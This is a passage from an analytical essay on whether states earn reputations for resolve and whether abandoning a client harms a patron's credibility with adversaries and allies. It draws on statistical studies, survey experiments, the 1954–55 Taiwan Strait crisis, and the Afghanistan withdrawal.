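Schelling worried most about what the Soviets would conclude from American retreats. Hopf's *Peripheral Visions* (1994) examined how Soviet leaders and commentators interpreted American victories and defeats in the Third World between 1965 and 1990. According to *Revisiting Reputation*, Hopf found that Soviet leaders did not use American conduct in peripheral regions to predict what the United States would do in Europe or East Asia.

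This is strong evidence against the claim that losing Saigon would endanger Berlin, but weaker evidence against the claim that it would endanger another country like South Vietnam. The Soviets could be certain that the United States would fight for West Germany and still expect less resistance in Africa. Soviet aircraft did help carry Cuban troops to Angola within a year of Saigon's fall, although by then Congress had cut off American aid to the other side, so Moscow had direct evidence of American policy in Angola. Hopf's findings can reassure a patron worried about its major alliances, but a client in a minor region can still argue that its fall would encourage challenges in other minor regions.

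Hopf also had to rely heavily on public statements by Soviet officials and writers. They had a reason to portray the United States as aggressive even after it had suffered a defeat, because the threat justified Soviet military spending. Another political scientist, John Orme, argued in 1992 that Soviet leaders did see a lack of American resolve in several earlier retreats. Both could be right if Moscow drew that inference only sometimes, but then neither conclusion gives a patron much guidance about its next retreat.

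### Two centuries of disputes

Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo used statistics to test whether countries that back down face more challenges afterwards. Earlier statistical studies had given mixed answers. Those by Paul Huth and colleagues found that conciliatory states fared worse in later dealings with the same opponent, but many of them also found that bullying had bad effects. Vesna Danilovic found that a great power's interests in a dispute predicted the success of deterrence better than its reputation did.

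*Revisiting Reputation* uses a standard list of 2,332 militarized disputes between 1816 and 2001, ranging from threats and border violations to wars. For each pair of countries in each year, it records whether the first started a dispute with the second. Who started the dispute matters because a government that has just backed down may pick a fight to restore its image. A count of all its disputes could include this aggression as evidence that other countries doubted its resolve.

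The study counted only the clearest cases of weakness and firmness. A country acquired a bad reputation by yielding without using force, and a good one by using force and winning. Stalemates and compromises were excluded, since an observer could interpret them either way. Each reputation counted fully in the next year, then lost a tenth of its original strength every year until it disappeared.

A country that had yielded the year before was more than two and a half times as likely to face a challenge from a given state as one that had not yielded for ten years. Part of this difference arises because countries involved in many disputes have more chances both to yield and to face new challenges. After adjusting for that, the country that had yielded was still more than twice as likely to be challenged. The result also held when each pair of countries was compared only with itself over time,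 which removes the effect of lasting differences such as geography.

Victory seemed to reduce later challenges, though the effect was smaller. A country that had not won a fight in ten years was 50 percent more likely to face a challenge than one that had won the year before. This fits Mercer's claim that adversaries can earn a reputation for resolve, but the finding about yielding does not fit his claim that they rarely earn one for weakness.

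Onlookers also responded when a country yielded, but less strongly than the opponent to whom it had yielded. Excluding that opponent from the analysis lowered the increase in the risk of a challenge from over 100 percent to about 60 percent. Yielding in a territorial dispute made a new territorial challenge more than fifteen times as likely, while yielding over something else had a much smaller effect that could have been due to chance. In Sartori's terms, resolve seems to carry over mainly between similar disputes.

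These comparisons cannot settle what caused the later challenges, because a country that yields may give up something that helped protect it. After the Munich agreement, Czechoslovakia lost its border fortifications, and Hitler occupied the rest of the Czech lands six months later. He could see that the Czechs could no longer defend themselves, even if his opinion of their courage had not changed. The comparisons control for each country's overall military and economic capabilities, but such measures are too broad to capture the loss of a line of forts.

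### Where past conduct may be hiding

If past conduct has such an effect, Press should have found leaders discussing it. *Revisiting Reputation* offers two explanations of why he did not.

One problem with Press's evidence is that leaders may have used past conduct to judge an opponent's interests. Suppose a government watches its neighbour give up two islands without a fight and concludes that the neighbour cares little about islands. Ten years later, an adviser says the neighbour will not fight for a third island because it has little interest in it. A historian who reads only the adviser's memo would count it as evidence that leaders judge resolve by current interests, even though the judgement came from past conduct. Press briefly acknowledged this possibility but mostly looked for leaders who cited past behaviour directly.

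The second explanation is that reputation may matter most before a crisis starts, whereas Press studied crises that had already begun. Before a crisis, a government considering a challenge has to rely largely on what it already knows. Once the crisis begins, it can watch the other side move troops, negotiate and make threats, so it has less reason to discuss old disputes. Political scientists distinguish "general deterrence", which discourages challenges, from "immediate deterrence", which discourages an attack during a crisis.

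Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in April 1982 illustrates both explanations. Foreign Minister Nicanor Costa Méndez thought Britain would negotiate rather than fight, because it had done so over its colonial interests since the Suez crisis of 1956. The most recent example was Rhodesia, where he thought Britain had abandoned 600,000 British subjects. According to *Revisiting Reputation*, the Argentines discussed this record before the invasion but hardly mentioned it while the British fleet was on its way.

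The Argentines also had direct evidence that Britain cared little about the Falklands, because in 1981 the British government had announced that it would withdraw the naval patrol ship that served the area. This makes it hard to know how much Suez and Rhodesia added to their doubts about British resolve. Costa Méndez was also wrong, since Britain fought and won. Britain had a reputation for giving up colonies, but Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo explain that the British did not see the Falklands as a colony in that sense. A patron can therefore have a reputation that encourages a challenge and still intend to resist it.

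Their other example is Saddam Hussein, whose doubts about American resolve went back to the 1980s. He pointed out that the United States had left Lebanon after an attack killed some of its marines. He became more convinced that it would not accept heavy losses to remove him when it decided not to march on Baghdad in 1991, withdrew from Somalia and was reluctant to risk casualties in Kosovo in 1999. In 2003 he again refused to comply with American demands, and the Americans overthrew him.

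### What American threats have achieved

Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain, whose article on American threats had prompted Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's essay, draws a different lesson from Saddam. She argues in *Doubling Down on Reputation* (War on the Rocks, 2016) that he expected the Americans to attack and chose to resist anyway. She reports that the United States carried out every such threat it made in a crisis between 1945 and 2007, but that most of its threats after the Cold War failed. Weak states should have given in if a record of following through were enough.

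She distinguishes three kinds of resolve: the willingness to start military action, to bear its costs, and to inflict violence on the opponent. A powerful country with a modern air force can show the first without showing the others. In 2011, for example, the United States was quick to bomb Libya but unwilling to send ground troops. On this account, bombing one country to impress another mostly proves a willingness to start military action, which the other country already believed.

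Her point about costs is a good one, but reputation still played a part. Saddam believed that Americans would not accept heavy casualties, based on their conduct in Lebanon, Somalia and Kosovo. That belief is also a reputation, though it concerned their tolerance for losses rather than whether they would keep their word when they made threats.

The high failure rate of American threats is also weaker evidence than it looks. A government that takes American power seriously may avoid provoking a threat. The governments that Washington does threaten will then include an unusual number that have already decided to resist.

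Pfundstein Chamberlain's more serious criticism is that *Revisiting Reputation* does not measure reputation. The paper defines reputation as what others believe about a state's willingness to risk war, but its data record who won and who yielded. In a shorter post, *The Credibility Myth Revisited*, she calls the findings invalid for this reason. She thinks they show only that states good at winning disputes are less likely to end up in another. Onlookers often disagree about who won a dispute, and there is no reason to assume they all draw the same conclusion.

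She is right that the data don't record anyone's beliefs. But "good at winning" fits the results about victory better than the results about yielding, which concern countries that gave in without a fight. Other states, including ones not involved in the first dispute, challenge these countries more often. A natural explanation is that the challengers expect them to give in again, though the Czech example shows that there are others. The study gives good evidence that yielding predicts further challenges, but weaker evidence that a changed belief is the reason.

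The Syrian crisis of 2013 shows how hard it is to tell what adversaries believe, even in a well-known case. Despite his "red line", President Obama had not responded to eleven earlier chemical attacks when sarin killed some 1,400 people near Damascus. He then prepared air strikes, and Syria agreed to give up its declared chemical weapons. Harvey and Mitton think that America's record in Iraq helped convince President Bashar al-Assad and his Russian backers that the threat was serious. A sceptic can reply that the American warships in the eastern Mediterranean were enough to convince them. Both explanations fit the agreement. Syrian forces still used sarin again in 2017, and President Trump responded with cruise missiles.

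Some critics blamed Obama's decision not to bomb Syria for Russia's 2014 invasion of Ukraine. Fyodor Lukyanov, who edits a Russian foreign policy journal, told a journalist that the two crises had nothing to do with each other. He is better placed than most to know how Russian leaders think, but he did not take part in the decision to invade.

### What experiments show

Experimenters can measure beliefs directly and control what people learn about a country's past. In *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo 2021), American adults read about crises between two unnamed countries and judged how likely each was to stand firm. The researchers randomly varied many features of each country, including its military strength, its stakes, its record in earlier crises and its behavior in the current one. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate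 the effect of a country's record separately from the effect of its military strength.

The participants used all of these. Kertzer and colleagues call them "intuitive deterrence theorists" because they relied on roughly the same considerations as the textbooks. This suggests that Past Actions and Current Calculus are compatible. People can consider a country's army and interests and still give some weight to whether it backed down last time.

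*Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, by Renshon, Dafoe and Huth, reports two experiments that help estimate how much a country's past conduct affects judgments of its resolve. The first, in August 2014, presented 1,804 Americans with a territorial dispute between "Country A" and "Country B". The second used a detailed confrontation between the United States and Iran, adapted from a war game. In both, some participants read that a country had backed down in past crises and others read that it had stood firm. All then estimated the chance that it would stand firm now.

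| | Countries A and B | United States and Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate if the country backed down before | 35% | 32% |
| Estimate if the country stood firm before | 80% | 66% |
| Difference | 45 points | 34 points |

These effects are very large. In the first experiment, a country's record mattered about equally whether the country was stronger than its opponent, weaker or evenly matched. The smaller effect in the Iran experiment is probably closer to reality, since participants knew more about the countries and had their own opinions.

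Both designs also make an effect easier to find. The researchers told participants plainly what the country had done, whereas real governments argue about it. They also paid participants a bonus for remembering the details, which included the country's record. In the first experiment the earlier disputes were with the same opponent, so its 45-point effect is weak evidence of what Country C would conclude. A patron's fear that dropping one client will encourage enemies elsewhere depends on Country C's conclusion.

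Members of the public may also judge resolve differently from leaders. Chubb, Yoxon and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?*, describe an earlier experiment in which Israeli elites' attitudes to military force affected how they interpreted signals of resolve. Kertzer and colleagues had found no such effect among American citizens.

### Leaders or states

A country can shed a bad reputation by changing its government if observers attach the reputation to the leader rather than the state. Renshon and colleagues tested which they do by telling some participants that a different leader had been in power during the earlier crises. In the first experiment, the country's past conduct still changed estimates by 35 points, so most of the reputation survived a change of leader.

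Past conduct had a stronger effect when the same leader was still in office, especially if that leader had more power over foreign policy. Keeping the same leader added 16 points to the effect when the leader had very little control over foreign policy and 24 points when the leader had complete control. In the Iran experiment, the figures were 5 and 11. Participants seem to have considered who made the earlier decisions and whether that person would make the next one.

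Danielle Lupton's *Reputation for Resolve* (2020) uses experiments and the history of American dealings with Khrushchev to argue that individual leaders acquire their own reputations early in office and then find them hard to change. Khrushchev formed a low opinion of Kennedy in 1961, after the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs and a summit in Vienna, and Kennedy had to work to correct it. Press had examined how the Americans judged Khrushchev, so his findings do not rule this out.

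*Revisiting Reputation*, by contrast, found no clear difference based on whether the leader who had backed down was still in power. This may be because its data cover many kinds of government over nearly two centuries, which could easily hide a difference that shows up when participants read about one all-powerful leader.

A new president who leaves a client early can blame a predecessor for the commitment but, if Lupton is right, does so while other governments are forming their first impressions of the president. Duck of Minerva's *Will Afghanistan Hurt U.S. Credibility?* (2021) makes this point about President Biden, who withdrew from Afghanistan in his first year. It adds that he had promised to withdraw, so observers could also conclude that he kept his word, even though the chaotic evacuation damaged his reputation for competence.

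Leaders may be able to earn a reputation for resolve without a foreign crisis. *Domestic Sources of International Reputation* cites an aide to the Democratic Speaker of the House who said that President Reagan's dismissal of striking air traffic controllers in 1981 impressed Soviet officials. This is one second-hand report, but if domestic conduct counts, a patron has easier ways to earn that reputation than defending a client it does not need.

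### Growing agreement and newer doubts

*Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* describes recent books as an important step towards consensus that reputation matters in world politics. Researchers now debate when it matters, and many agree that one condition is similarity between the past situation and the current one. The review criticized scholars for neglecting the psychology of the person doing the judging, and they have since made some progress on it.

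In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Carly Wayne, Joshua Kertzer and two colleagues had groups of people assess an adversary's resolve, since leaders usually decide with advisers. According to Chubb and colleagues, the groups tended to rate the adversary as more resolute than individuals did. If cabinets behave the same way, an adversary's government may be slower to dismiss a patron as weak than one person would be given the same history.

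Chubb and colleagues surveyed 13,051 people in eleven countries around China in 2022. Each participant imagined a deadly collision or border clash between Chinese forces and those of their own country, after which China demanded the arrest of the commander involved. On average, participants put the chance that China would use force at 64 percent. Those who thought China militarily strong put it about six points higher than those who did not. People who disliked China also saw it as more resolute, and dislike predicted this about as strongly as perceived military strength did. This is consistent with Mercer's expectation that people see adversaries as determined, but people could also dislike China because they believe it is ready to use force.

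China's past conduct had less obvious influence. People thought economic punishment and force almost equally likely, with average estimates of 64.4 and 64.2 percent, even though China has often punished other countries economically in recent years and has not fought a large war for decades. Estimates were also not consistently higher in India, Vietnam and the Philippines, the three countries that Chubb and colleagues list as recent targets of Chinese force. Vietnam's average was 68 percent, but India's was 58, the lowest of the eleven countries.

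These country averages do not control for other differences, and the Indian scenario was set on land rather than at sea. They still suggest that a record matters less when people already have strong feelings about a country and have not just been reminded of what it did. The large effects in the experiments may therefore be close to the most that a record can matter.

### Whether a reputation is worth a war

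Evidence that adversaries notice a retreat does not show that a patron should fight to avoid one. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo argue that reputation matters, yet they think losses on the scale of the Korean War would be far too great to accept for it today. They consider such losses easier to justify during the Cold War, when the United States was certain to confront the same rival repeatedly. Harvey and Mitton also call it foolish to fight solely for a reputation for resolve.

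A rough calculation shows why someone can accept the statistical findings and still want to leave. Suppose a patron normally faces one new dispute every two years. Backing down doubles that rate in the following year, and the increase then shrinks by a tenth of its original size each year, as in *Revisiting Reputation*. Over ten years the patron can expect

0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.8 + … + 0.1) = 2.75

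extra disputes. In the earlier example, the patron lost 3 a year by supporting its client, or 30 over the same ten years. Staying to avoid the extra disputes would make sense only if each of them cost the patron about 11. Few militarized disputes become wars, so the average cost may be much lower than that. But a patron that expects one of them to be a major war could reasonably decide to stay.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's best argument for making some sacrifice to protect a reputation for resolve is that a country with commitments in many regions cannot concentrate its forces in all of them at once. If a retreat encourages several challengers at the same time, the damage could be much greater than if the country dealt with each separately. Britain faced this problem as its empire dissolved. A patron with one other ally has less reason to worry about it.

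The doubling may also overstate the effect of a patron abandoning a client, because it comes from countries that gave in without using force. When *Revisiting Reputation* includes countries that fought before yielding, the effect is sometimes smaller. The United States left South Vietnam and Afghanistan only after years of fighting, which observers could take as a sign of persistence as much as weakness. According to Duck of Minerva, anyone who watched the United States spend twenty years and a trillion dollars in Afghanistan is unlikely to conclude that it abandons its commitments lightly. A client that has already received that much help will find it harder to argue that another year of it will save its patron's reputation.

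## Whether allies lose faith when another ally is abandoned

A patron's other allies have at least as much reason as its enemies to watch how it treats a client, because they have to decide whether to sign treaties with the patron, host its bases, and rely on it instead of building up their own forces. Treaties leave a public record, so researchers can check whether states that break their promises have more trouble finding allies afterwards.

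### The price of a broken alliance

*The Costs of Reneging* (Gibler 2008) shifted the statistical study of reputation from crises to alliances. It found that states that had honoured their commitments were more likely to find allies later. Gibler attributed a broken alliance to the leader who broke it, so a new leader started with a clean record. *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation* (Crescenzi, Kathman, Kleinberg and colleagues 2012) attributed it to the state and treated its effect as fading with time. This study too found that past violations affected a state's chances of forming new alliances.

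Kimball and Alatassi (2009), in *Previous commitments & future promises*, object that Gibler's models ignore how power and democracy change the effect of a bad record. This matters for patrons because a great power that breaks its treaties can still offer protection that few others can, so it may keep attracting allies when a small state with the same record might not.

Many states that have broken alliances find new partners. In *International reputation and alliance portfolios* (2019), Narang and LeVeck examined the terms such states get. Their data include 71 violations of two-party alliances between 1919 and 1989, equal to about a quarter of the number of alliances active in that period. They also looked at about 600 occasions when a state entered a new alliance that obliged its members to fight.

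Each past violation made it about 4 percent more likely that the new alliance would have three or more members instead of two. Narang and LeVeck explain this by comparing alliances to investments. A state whose only ally has a 40 percent chance of deserting has the same chance of fighting alone. With three such allies, each deciding independently, that chance falls to about 6 percent (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). States therefore have reason to admit a doubtful partner to a larger group but avoid depending on it alone.

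States may also form extra alliances as insurance against an unreliable ally. When a state's least trustworthy two-party ally had one more violation on its record, the state had about 5 percent more two-party alliances. But Narang and LeVeck concede that this could be because a state with many allies is more likely to have a bad one.

States that had broken more alliance promises also tended to bring more military power to their alliances. They may have had to offer more to make up for the risk of allying with them. Alternatively, powerful states may break more promises because they can withstand the consequences, and other states still accept them as allies.

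These effects are modest. A state's record of violations added only about one percentage point to the share of the variation the statistical model explained. Violations may harm a patron even less if its allies have no alternative. The political scientist Gregory Miller argues that a potential ally's reputation will matter little to a state that has no other potential ally.

But counting new treaties misses much of the damage a patron might fear. An ally can keep its treaty, stop trusting it, and start work on a nuclear weapon. The violations also end in 1989, because states have terminated almost no alliances since then.

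LeVeck and Narang (2017), in *How International Reputation Matters*, argue that breaking an alliance is a useful signal only if it separates states that keep their promises from those that don't. Observers learn little when a patron abandons an ally that even a trustworthy patron would probably have left, as with the hopeless client discussed earlier.

### Loyalty and reliability

These arguments assume that abandoning a client can never improve the patron's standing with its other allies. Henry disputes this because he thinks allies want a patron to be reliable rather than loyal in every dispute. He defines reliability as how closely two allies agree on the value of particular interests and how to pursue them. A perfectly reliable patron would pose no risk of abandonment or entrapment.

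Two allies can draw opposite conclusions from the same act. Henry imagines a patron with three allies, one of which starts a war. The second ally thinks the war is reckless and hopes the patron will stay out. The third feels threatened by the same enemy and hopes the patron will help destroy that enemy. If the patron joins the war, both learn something about what it values. The second will then consider the patron less reliable, and the third will consider it more reliable.

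Henry concludes that allies judge a patron's interests rather than its character, and that states therefore do not have reputations for loyalty. This is partly a dispute over words. An ally that sees its patron give up a client to avoid a war may infer that the patron will usually put avoiding war first, and that belief, drawn from past conduct, could also be called a reputation. Henry's more important claim is that the ally may welcome that priority.

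### What America's allies asked for in 1954–55

Henry tests his argument on the first Taiwan Strait crisis. Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government, which ruled Taiwan, also held Quemoy, a small island near the Chinese mainland. Communist China shelled the island in September 1954. The United States had never publicly promised to defend Quemoy or the nearby Matsu islands, but it had encouraged the Nationalists to hold them. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles feared that a retreat would have disastrous consequences in South Korea, Japan and the Philippines.

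The requests of seven other American allies, as Henry reconstructs them from diplomatic records, were as follows:

| Ally | What it wanted from Washington |
|---|---|
| Britain | A Nationalist withdrawal from the islands, and no public promise to defend them |
| New Zealand | A ceasefire through the United Nations, and a purely defensive treaty with Taiwan |
| Australia | A withdrawal, in exchange for a wider alliance to protect Taiwan itself |
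| Canada | No nuclear war with China, which it would refuse to join |
| Japan | No war over the islands |
| Philippines | A defence of the islands |
| South Korea | A defence of the islands, and a chance to resume its war with the North |

The first five allies feared entrapment, and some of them changed American policy. In January 1955 President Eisenhower planned to help the Nationalists evacuate the Tachen Islands and, in return, to guarantee Quemoy publicly. The British objected that a guarantee would encourage the Nationalists to stay on Quemoy, and reminded Dulles that he had said holding it might require nuclear weapons. Because of pressure from its other allies, Washington made its promise to Chiang in private and told him it might disown the promise if it leaked.

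By March the allies were objecting publicly. The British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told the House of Commons that the Nationalists should leave Quemoy and Matsu. He said privately that "not one percent of British people" would support a war over them.

Japan had special reason to worry, because its 1951 treaty let the United States use bases there without the Japanese government's permission. Dulles repeatedly said that a retreat would alarm the Japanese. But the American ambassador in Tokyo, John Allison, reported that they would probably greet the loss of the islands "with relief, even praise" if the Americans stood aside. He also warned that an American nuclear attack on China could turn Japan neutral.

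The two allies that wanted Washington to stand firm, the Philippines and South Korea, had different reasons. Felino Neri, an adviser to the Philippine president, told American diplomats that a retreat from Quemoy and Matsu would mean "a retreat in all of Asia". The American embassy considered such fears genuine, but thought most Filipinos wrongly assumed that any fighting would stay local. South Korea's leaders were less afraid of a wider war, because they hoped it would let them attack the North.

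These two governments are the best evidence in this case for the domino theory's account of allies. As Mercer would also predict, they took little comfort from America's new treaty with Taiwan and worried a great deal about American reluctance to defend the islands. But both were so dependent on the United States that they could do little except complain, which is why Henry thinks Washington could safely discount their concerns. If he is right, the allies most afraid of abandonment may also be those whose loss of faith does the patron the least harm.

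In early April Eisenhower decided not to defend the islands and sent envoys to persuade Chiang to leave them. Chiang refused, but China soon offered talks and the crisis subsided. The allies therefore never saw the United States force its client to retreat. Their requests show what they wanted beforehand, but they might have felt differently after an actual retreat.

The requests also concerned a few small islands, not Taiwan itself. Australia was willing to discuss joining a wider alliance to protect Taiwan, and Allison thought the Japanese would approve of defending it if necessary. So the crisis is good evidence that allies don't want a patron to support a client without limit, but much weaker evidence that they would accept the patron abandoning the client altogether.

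Simón (2021), in *Article Review 1063*, adds that the United States deliberately left unclear whether its treaty with Taiwan covered the islands, so they are a doubtful test of how allies respond when a patron breaks a commitment. He also points out that Henry's theory explains what allies want in a crisis but not how they judge the patron's other commitments in peacetime, when they make many of their defence decisions.

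Henry gives two shorter examples involving Japan. In May 1950, after American troops had left South Korea and Washington had wavered over Nationalist China, Japan secretly sent a delegation to say it wanted American forces to stay after the occupation ended. In the 1970s, when President Jimmy Carter planned to withdraw troops from South Korea, Japan responded by expanding its military and economic cooperation with Seoul.

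In both cases the Japanese seem to have feared abandonment after watching how the United States treated another country. But they responded by offering to host American forces and by working more closely with another American ally, neither of which did the United States much harm. A patron that wants its allies to spend more on their own defence may even benefit from some doubt. The danger is that an ally will make terms with the enemy or, if it has enough money and engineers, build nuclear weapons.

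An ally's preferences can also change during a war. Europeans at first welcomed America's decision to defend South Korea in 1950, according to work by Thomas Christensen that Henry cites. They later worried that the Americans would exhaust themselves in an unimportant place or start a third world war. Schelling thought the war protected American credibility, but some of the allies it was supposed to reassure became more afraid of escalation.

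A patron may be able to use the connection between its alliances against its clients. Henry's 2022 book *Reliability and Alliance Interdependence* argues that the United States can use its treatment of one ally to show the others what behaviour it will accept. Abandoning a client that provoked a war would frighten allies that were planning something similar, and the patron might want that effect.

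### Forces that become available elsewhere

An ally with no fear of entrapment may still be glad when a patron leaves a client, because the patron can then use its soldiers, ships and money elsewhere. Simón argues that an ally can tolerate a patron's unreliability in a distant region as long as the patron's resources are available to protect the ally. He and Tongfi Kim call this a trade-off between reputation and prioritization. In his view, American allies in Asia and Europe faced this trade-off under President Barack Obama, who shifted attention towards Asia before Russia's annexation of Crimea led to talk of a shift back to Europe.

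Suppose an ally thinks there is an 80 percent chance that its patron would come to its aid and a 60 percent chance that this aid would be enough. It would put its chance of rescue at 0.8 × 0.6, or 48 percent. After the patron abandons a distant client, the ally thinks the patron is slightly less willing to help (75 percent) but better able to (70 percent). The ally's estimate of its chance of rescue rises to about 53 percent, even though the patron's reputation has suffered.

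A neighbour of the abandoned client is less likely to benefit. If the victorious enemy is now on its border, the neighbour may think the patron's help would be enough only half the time. Even if it still thinks the patron is 75 percent likely to help, its estimated chance of rescue falls to about 38 percent. It would then have reason to lose confidence without thinking any worse of the patron's character.

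According to Good Authority's *Did the U.S. withdrawal from Afghanistan harm U.S. credibility?* (2023), Ronald Krebs and Jennifer Spindel found that European allies largely cheered the American exit from Vietnam because they believed it would let the United States devote more money, equipment and attention to defending them. American leaders had feared that losing the war would make Europeans doubt them, but many Europeans were more immediately worried about how much the United States was spending on it.

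Asian allies saw the Vietnam War differently from European allies, as one would expect if distance matters. Thailand and the Philippines, which were much closer to the North Vietnamese army, adjusted their policies towards China in 1975.

### The withdrawal from Afghanistan

The American withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021 let researchers study these reactions with modern surveys. The Trump administration had agreed to leave in a February 2020 deal with the Taliban, and President Biden carried out the withdrawal. The Taliban took the capital, Kabul, on 15 August 2021, much sooner than the Biden administration had expected, and television viewers around the world watched the chaotic evacuation at its airport.

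In early 2022 D. G. Kim, Joshua Byun and Jiyoung Ko ran survey experiments on the American, South Korean and Chinese publics. They reminded some respondents of the withdrawal and said nothing about it to others. They told a further group that leaving Afghanistan might allow the United States to shift military forces to East Asia. They then asked about confidence in American promises to defend allies in general and South Korea in particular. As Good Authority reports, the results were:

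| | American respondents | South Korean and Chinese respondents |
|---|---|---|
| What they estimated | How confident foreigners would be | How confident they were themselves |
| After a reminder of the withdrawal | Slightly lower confidence | No detectable change |
| After also hearing that forces might move to East Asia | Not reported | Higher confidence |

Americans expected the withdrawal to damage their country's credibility with South Koreans, but South Koreans who had just read about it were no less confident in the United States than those who had not. This fits the distinction between a patron's fear for its reputation (premise 4) and others thinking less of its promises (premise 3). If American officials share the public's expectation, a client could exploit their fear of losing credibility even though no loss would occur.

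The gap is easy to exaggerate, though, because the reminder had only a small effect on Americans, and researchers may fail to detect an effect of similar size in another country.

A more serious problem is that the experiment measured the effect of a reminder. By early 2022 most South Koreans had heard about Kabul. If the news had already shaken their confidence in August 2021, it would have done so in every group, and comparing the groups would not reveal the drop. The experiment therefore shows that reminding people of Afghanistan did not lower their confidence any further. This is still useful to know, since a client's warnings work largely by reminding people of such events.

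*Foreign Policy Failures and Global Attitudes Towards Great Powers* (Myrick and Marble, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing approval of American leadership before and after the fall of Kabul on 15 August 2021. Gallup happened to be asking people in 24 countries about this at the time. Among 17,258 respondents interviewed within thirty days of the fall, approval was about 7 percentage points lower after it than before. Part of that difference arose because Gallup was interviewing in different countries at different times. After adjusting for this, for existing trends, and for respondents' age, gender and education, Myrick and Marble estimate a drop of 4.7 points.

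That is a large change for a single event, given that similar studies found that a visit by a foreign leader raises approval of that country's leadership by 2.3 points on average. But approval of American leadership had risen by 12 points when Biden replaced Donald Trump seven months earlier, so the fall of Kabul undid less than half that gain. Approval of Russia's and China's leaders did not rise after Kabul fell, which is some evidence against the idea that people who lose confidence in one great power turn to its rivals.

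Both studies can be right because they rely on different survey questions. Kim, Byun and Ko asked whether the United States would defend its allies, while Gallup asked whether US leaders were doing a good job. Someone who watched the evacuation could think those leaders incompetent without doubting that they would defend Japan. Myrick and Marble note that foreign publics had largely supported the decision to leave, so their estimate mostly reflects reactions to how the withdrawal was carried out.

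The studies also covered different people. Gallup's 24 countries included the NATO members Lithuania, Turkey and North Macedonia, but not Japan, South Korea, Australia or the Philippines. Most of the other countries surveyed, such as Tanzania, Uzbekistan and Venezuela, did not rely on American troops for their defense. The drop in approval is therefore weak evidence of how America's closest Asian allies reacted.

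A patron's military incompetence can also weaken an ally's confidence. Montgomery (2021), in *Credibility Controversies*, argues that states have reputations for military strength as well as for resolve. In twenty years in Afghanistan, the United States failed to defeat a much weaker enemy or to build an Afghan army that could survive without American support. An ally might reasonably wonder how well the US military would do against China, even if it had no doubt that the United States would fight.

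A war against insurgents is a poor guide to a naval war in the Pacific. But as Montgomery points out, American officials often cite their forces' combat experience as an advantage over China's, and much of that experience came from Afghanistan. They cannot easily claim that advantage while dismissing the war as evidence about their forces.

He doubts the resource effect in this case too. The United States had already withdrawn most of its troops before 2021, so few remained to send elsewhere. It also planned to keep watching and striking terrorists in Afghanistan from a distance, which would tie up aircraft and perhaps an aircraft carrier. South Koreans became more confident when researchers told them that forces might move to their region, but that confidence is unlikely to last if the forces never arrive.

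### Publics, governments and treaty allies

The surveys measured the opinions of ordinary people, but governments decide whether to leave an alliance or build nuclear weapons. Defence officials know how many American aircraft are within range and what American officers have told them in private. They should therefore have less to learn from events in Kabul than a citizen who rarely thinks about the alliance.

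A government that depends on voters cannot ignore their opinion of its patron. Myrick and Marble cite research showing that the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 changed foreign public opinion, which affected other governments' policies towards the United States. Anonymous surveys also have an advantage over official statements, because respondents have little to gain from misstating their views. A foreign minister has good reason to praise the patron in public whatever he believes, or to exaggerate his doubts to get more weapons.

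The United States had no treaty obligation to defend Afghanistan, and the war there had lasted twenty years. South Koreans have a defence treaty, an American garrison and an economy that matters to the United States, so they had several reasons to think their case was different. The surveys are therefore weak evidence of how South Koreans would react if Washington abandoned Japan.

Afghanistan is close to the right case for studying clients' leverage, though, because the United States had little other reason to stay. If abandoning such a client barely affects treaty allies, the reputational argument is weak in the cases where clients rely on it. The people with the most reason to fear the same fate lived in places that also had no alliance treaty with the United States, such as Taiwan and Ukraine. Good Authority suggests studying reactions there and in countries nearer to Afghanistan, such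 as India.

### Ukraine and the allies' own treatment

Changes in American policy towards Ukraine in 2025 raised the question again. Ukraine had no defence treaty with the United States, but it was fighting a Russian invasion with American weapons. In March, days after Presidents Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky quarrelled on camera at the White House, the United States suspended military aid and intelligence sharing for about a week.

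Asian leaders had already linked Ukraine's fate to their own. Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, warned in 2022 that "Ukraine today may be East Asia tomorrow". He was urging other countries to oppose aggression, and his remark does not show that he would have doubted the American alliance if Washington had stopped helping Ukraine. A cutoff could even have made Asian allies more confident, since weapons not sent to Ukraine might have been available to them.

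Polls from the first half of 2025 found little sign of greater confidence. In the Lowy Institute's March survey of Australians, 36 percent trusted the United States to act responsibly in the world, down 20 points from the year before. In a survey by the Japanese newspaper *Asahi Shimbun*, published in April, 77 percent doubted that the United States would protect Japan in a crisis, while 15 percent thought it would. The Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, found that about 76 percent of South Koreans wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons, up from about 71 percent in 2024.

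These results may also reflect a change in how Washington treated the allies themselves. It imposed tariffs on Australian steel and aluminium while the Lowy Institute was conducting its survey. Trump complained in March that America had to defend Japan but Japan did not have to defend America, which gave Japanese citizens a reason to doubt American protection regardless of what happened in Ukraine. Many South Koreans had wanted nuclear weapons for years, largely because North Korea has them.

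If Australians lost trust in Washington because of Ukraine, the Ukrainian government could argue that helping it would keep Australia's confidence. That argument would fail if tariffs were the cause, because Australians would be just as angry even if Washington armed Ukraine generously. A researcher could test the two explanations by telling some respondents about the suspension of aid to Ukraine, others about tariffs on their own country, others about both, and a final group about neither.

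The 12-point change in approval when Biden took office suggests that opinion of the United States depends heavily on who is president. A fall in trust after another change of president would therefore be expected even if Ukraine had not been an issue. Trust can also fall a long way without ending an alliance. In the same Lowy survey, 80 percent of Australians still considered the US alliance important to their security.

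### Who is watching

The bargaining model treats the reputation cost R as one number. But R is really a sum over all the patron's other relationships, and some of them may improve when it leaves a client. Suppose four allies are watching:

| Ally | Reaction if the patron leaves | Contribution to R |
|---|---|---|
| The client's neighbour | Fears that it is next | +6 |
| An ally that feared entrapment | Relieved, and cooperates more | −3 |
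| A distant ally | Expects more of the patron's forces | −2 |
| An ally with no stake | None | 0 |

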